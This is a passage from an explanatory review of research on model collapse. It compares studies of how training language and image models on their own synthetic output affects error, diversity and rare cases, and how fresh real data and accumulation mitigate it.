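Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly fine-tuned a text-to-image model on its own pictures. Image quality degraded severely in every case. They identified the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, as a key factor. Like a temperature below 1, strong guidance shifts the model's output in the same direction every time, and the π²/6 bound does not cover such errors.

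Damage can also pass from one model to the next through the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model for 50 generations on fixed-size mixtures of original technical text and the latest model's continuations of it. They ran two chains, one in which every generation restarted from the same base model and one in which each generation continued from the previous one's weights.

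To measure diversity, they turned the models' answers into vectors of 384 numbers and tracked how widely the vectors spread. Their main index fell by 151 in the first chain, where training restarted each generation, and by 1,537 in the second, where the weights carried over. The geometric mean of the spread over the 384 directions fell by about a third in the first chain and about 98% in the second. Both chains included real text in the training mixture. These results don't contradict the bound, because the runs measured diversity rather than test error and discarded older synthetic text. But the theorems and most of the experiments above assume that each generation starts afresh, which isn't the case when developers keep updating one model.

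### The amount of real data or its share

When synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, the amount of real data stays constant while its share falls towards zero. Kazdan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the amount from that of the share. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, used it to generate 100,000 responses, and kept the 55,000 that were no longer than 512 tokens. They then fine-tuned new models on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones.

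Both the amount and the share of real data mattered for test loss. Alone, the amount explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the share explained 34%. Adding either measure to the other improved the fit by far more than would be expected by chance. It is less certain that the amount explains more than the share, because the researchers chose the mathematical form for the share after looking at the results.

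The effect of synthetic data depended on how much real data there was. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data lowered the loss, and the best amount was around 1,000 synthetic examples. With more real data than that, adding synthetic examples almost always raised the loss. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data helped more than doubling the real data did.

The benefit for small datasets may partly come from the experiment's design. Kazdan and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned the generator on the full dataset, so its responses could pass on information from thousands of real examples that the small training sets lacked. A chain that began with only 128 real examples would not have that extra information. The experiment also covers only one round of synthetic data, so it measures the immediate harm from a low share of real data but not how that harm builds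 up over generations.

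## What counts as collapse, and which assumptions match real training

Some researchers say a model has collapsed if its test error rises and then levels off, while others take the levelling off as proof that it hasn't. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, with some papers using several. The definitions fall into three families.

| What goes wrong | Definitions in use |
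|---|---|
| Test error on real data | It rises catastrophically; it rises at all; it rises without limit |
| Shape of the distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero; distinct groups of cases vanish or blur together; rare cases vanish; the model produces things the real source never would |
| Value of more data | The scaling law changes, meaning the formula that relates a model's loss to the amount of training data |

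Whether the StyleGAN2 face experiment shows collapse depends on the definition. In the chain of models that kept the real data, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth model and then stayed flat. Alemohammad's group counted any increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's group counted only growth without limit, so they drew opposite conclusions from the same chart.

Definitions of collapse still differ. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), for instance, uses the term for any decline in performance on held-out data.

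### What an average can hide

Test error is an average over all real data, so damage to rare cases barely changes it. If one passage in a thousand concerns an obscure subject and a model's loss on those passages rises by 2, its perplexity on them increases more than sevenfold, but its average loss rises by only 0.002.

Whether accumulating data protects rare cases depends on the kind of error. In the simple model that copies word frequencies, a word in the original corpus can never leave the pool when data accumulates, and its expected share stays constant. In the long run, random drift changes that share by about 8% for a word that appeared 100 times in the original corpus and by about 80% for a word that appeared once. Systematic errors are more dangerous. The face generators described above stopped producing faces with glasses even though they trained on all the accumulated data.

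Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose some rare cases and some distinct groups of cases, but they do not know how many or how fast. They also note that research comparing data replacement with accumulation had focused on average error and had not settled how the choice affects the other kinds of collapse.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies a loss that occurs before the final model is fitted. Analysts with thousands of variables, such as gene measurements, often rank them by how strongly each relates to the outcome and keep only the top few. If earlier models supplied the outcome labels, this step can discard variables that matter, and no later fit can recover them. Accumulating data makes the ranking more precise, but this helps only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data.

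An average can also mislead in the other direction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, by Shirong Xu, Hengzhi He and Guang Cheng, reports 10,000 chains that repeatedly estimated the variance of a bell curve from 100 points, replacing the data each time and starting from a true variance of 1. After 500 generations, more than 70% of the chains had a fitted variance below 0.05, yet the average squared error exceeded 12,000. The largest fitted variance was above 10,000, and that chain alone added at least 10,000 to the average error.

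A developer trains one sequence of models and cannot average over thousands. Xu, He and Cheng therefore define collapse as the fitted parameters ending up at least some fixed distance from the true values with a probability that tends to 1, however large the initial sample. The bell curve also collapses by this definition when synthetic data replaces the earlier data, because its variance almost always shrinks to zero.

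Accumulating data passes this stricter-sounding test, at least when estimating a mean. The expected squared error never exceeds 1.645σ²/n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of missing the true mean by δ or more is at most 1.645σ²/(nδ²), which shrinks as the batches get larger.

### The first model or an equal amount of real data

The π²/6 bound compares each later model with the first, but later models train on far more data and would have improved if all of it were real. In the regression example above, the first model's error was 0.1, and the hundredth model's error was 0.163 when data accumulated. A model trained on 100 batches of real data would have had an error of about 0.0009.

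In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) define a model as collapsing if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit. By that standard, accumulating data without adding new real data does not prevent collapse, because the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations.

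Their own theorems concern several models that learn from one another's latest output. If a group of models trains only on output from within the group, the group's errors keep growing. Any outside model that keeps taking a fixed share of its data from the group also collapses, even if most of its training data is real.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, arrived at a similarly pessimistic result without any chain at all. They analysed a single round of linear regression on n points, of which a share p is synthetic. The synthetic labels come from weights that differ from the true ones by a random error, with expected squared size c². When n is large compared with the number of inputs d, the fit is close to a weighted average of the true and the wrong weights. It therefore inherits a fraction p of the mistake, and the test error is approximately

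σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and warn in their abstract that 1% of synthetic data can be enough to cause it. That is true, but the formula squares the synthetic share, so the floor at 1% is very low. The table uses σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 0.1, as if the first model in the regression example had made the labels.

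| Synthetic share | Error that remains | Points needed before noise falls to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00001 | 10 million |
| 10% | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 4,000 |

Even if a developer knows which points are synthetic and can give them less weight, the best weight for them approaches zero as the amount of data grows, which amounts to discarding them.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Dohmatob and colleagues saw the predicted plateau. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on simple stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement. They expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

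All of this is consistent with the π²/6 bound. In the accumulating regression chain, the error stays bounded, but adding more batches never brings it below the first model's error, so the scaling law has flattened.

The two sides also let different quantities grow. Dey and Donoho increase the batch size, which makes every model in the chain more accurate and so reduces the errors in its synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the labelling error c² fixed while the real data grow without limit. A fixed error is a reasonable assumption for text that an old model has already left on the web, but a poor one for a chain in which each new generator learns from more real data than the last. Whether a constant supply of real data is enough depends on whether this error stays fixed or shrinks.

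### Five assumptions about pretraining

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to determine which results matter by comparing each study with the pretraining of leading models, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from web-scale data. They assumed that developers use more computing power and more and better data over time, that synthetic data accumulates alongside old and new real data, and that the real share falls. The training data for Meta's Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version to 15 trillion in the third. Under these assumptions, they concluded that test error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit.

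They also argued that collapse would be slow even when synthetic data replaces real data. In the word-copying model, the expected number of generations until only one word remains is proportional to the size of the corpus times its entropy, a measure of variety. For a corpus the size of the public web, they wrote, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing. But a word that appears once in the corpus usually disappears within ten generations, long before only one word remains.

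Schaeffer and colleagues raise some objections to their own argument. The five conditions may be inaccurate or may change, and they leave out later stages of training. Someone might also think caution is worth its drawbacks, since a web full of poor synthetic text would be hard to clean up.

The theorems behind the optimistic forecast do not meet the five conditions either. The basic accumulate chain adds no real data after the first batch and filters nothing, which makes it harsher than real pretraining. But it also assumes that errors are random and that models respond smoothly to new data, which makes it milder in those respects. Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples show that the smoothness assumption can matter.

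New real data is the most obvious omission. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that the main reason to train a new model is real data that earlier models have not seen. Its test chain adds new real data at every stage, while the real share of the training data falls from 100% to about 15% over six stages.

### Fresh real data that nobody can pick out

Turgeman and Tirer analysed the case where new real data arrives mixed with synthetic data and nobody can tell them apart. They fit a bell curve to all the pooled data. Each new batch comes partly from the true distribution and partly from the latest fitted curve.

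Let rₜ be the real share of batch t, and wₜ the batch's size divided by the size of the pool once it has joined. On average, the batch removes a fraction rₜwₜ of the remaining error in the mean, while adding some noise of its own. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞.

With equal batches, wₜ is roughly 1/t, which makes the condition easy to check.

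| Real share of batch t | Terms of the sum | Does the fit converge to the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, for example 1% | 0.01/t | Yes |
| 1/log t | 1/(t log t) | Yes |
| 1/√t | 1/t^1.5 | No |

So the real share can fall to zero without preventing convergence, provided it falls slowly enough. In the last row, the error stays bounded but levels off above zero. The number of real points still grows without limit there, in proportion to √t, so a fit to those points alone would recover the true distribution if they could be identified. The pooled fit does not recover it because real points make up too small a share of the incoming data.

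Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Like Amin and colleagues, Turgeman and Tirer found that convergence slows once less than half of each batch is real. If the real share r is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls as 1/N^(2r) instead of 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. Halving this squared error takes a pool 32 times as large if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as large if 1% is.

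Detecting synthetic data helps most when it makes up most of each batch. In a pool of a million points with 5% to 10% real data in each batch, keeping only the real points would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. When synthetic points are a minority of each batch, the gain never exceeds a constant factor.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, adding 5,000 images at a time until the ninth model had 45,000. The first model, trained on 5,000 real images, had an FID of 33.8 (lower is better). The last column shows the result of training on only the real images in the final pool.

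| Synthetic share of each new batch | FID of the ninth model | FID with the real images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The order and the much larger benefit of detection at 75% both fit the theory. But the 75% chain reached about 27 by its third model and then stopped improving, whereas the theory predicts slow progress. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may explain this. From the fourth model on, they also started each model in that chain from the previous model's weights, while the other chains started afresh each time. They ran each chain only once.

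Systematic error could also produce such a plateau. Diffusion models normally stop removing noise slightly early to keep the calculation stable, which leaves their output a little blurred. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied chains in which each generation trains on a fixed share of fresh real data plus the latest model's output. Even if every model learns its training data perfectly, these chains settle on a mixture of copies of the real distribution, blurred to different degrees. With 10% fresh data, the average sample has gone through ten rounds of blurring. Fine detail and the separation between clusters fade first, while the overall error stays bounded. Stopping the noise removal later in each successive generation removes the build-up.

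The same group's *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) estimates how quickly fresh data shrinks old errors when the errors per generation are small. After ten generations, an error shrinks to about 12% of its original size if 10% of the data is fresh, and to about a millionth if half is. But if every generation adds new errors of at least some minimum size, the total error cannot fall to zero.

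### Evidence from language-model pretraining

The largest direct test of synthetic data in pretraining covers only one round of training on model output. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text with two kinds of synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model: rephrased web pages and textbook chapters written from scratch.

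Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data sizes. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. They helped as one-third of the mixture once the training set passed about 20 billion tokens, but hurt as two-thirds.

Kang and colleagues also extrapolated their loss curves to unlimited data and model size. Nearly every mixture that included synthetic text had a lower projected loss than web text alone, the reverse of what *Strong Model Collapse* would suggest. One reason may be that the paper's theorem measures error against the same source that supplies the real training data. Here the real data was raw web text, while the test passages came from Wikipedia and a curated collection, so the real data also differed from the test data. Unlike in a closed chain,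 the generator had also learned from data outside the experiment, and rephrasing kept each synthetic page tied to a page from the web.

For the largest models, the evidence is indirect. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models keep improving dramatically, although developers commonly train them on uncurated web data that may include earlier models' output. These gains are hard to reconcile with a general stall, but the effect of synthetic data can't be separated from the effects of more computing power, more data and better filtering on this evidence alone.
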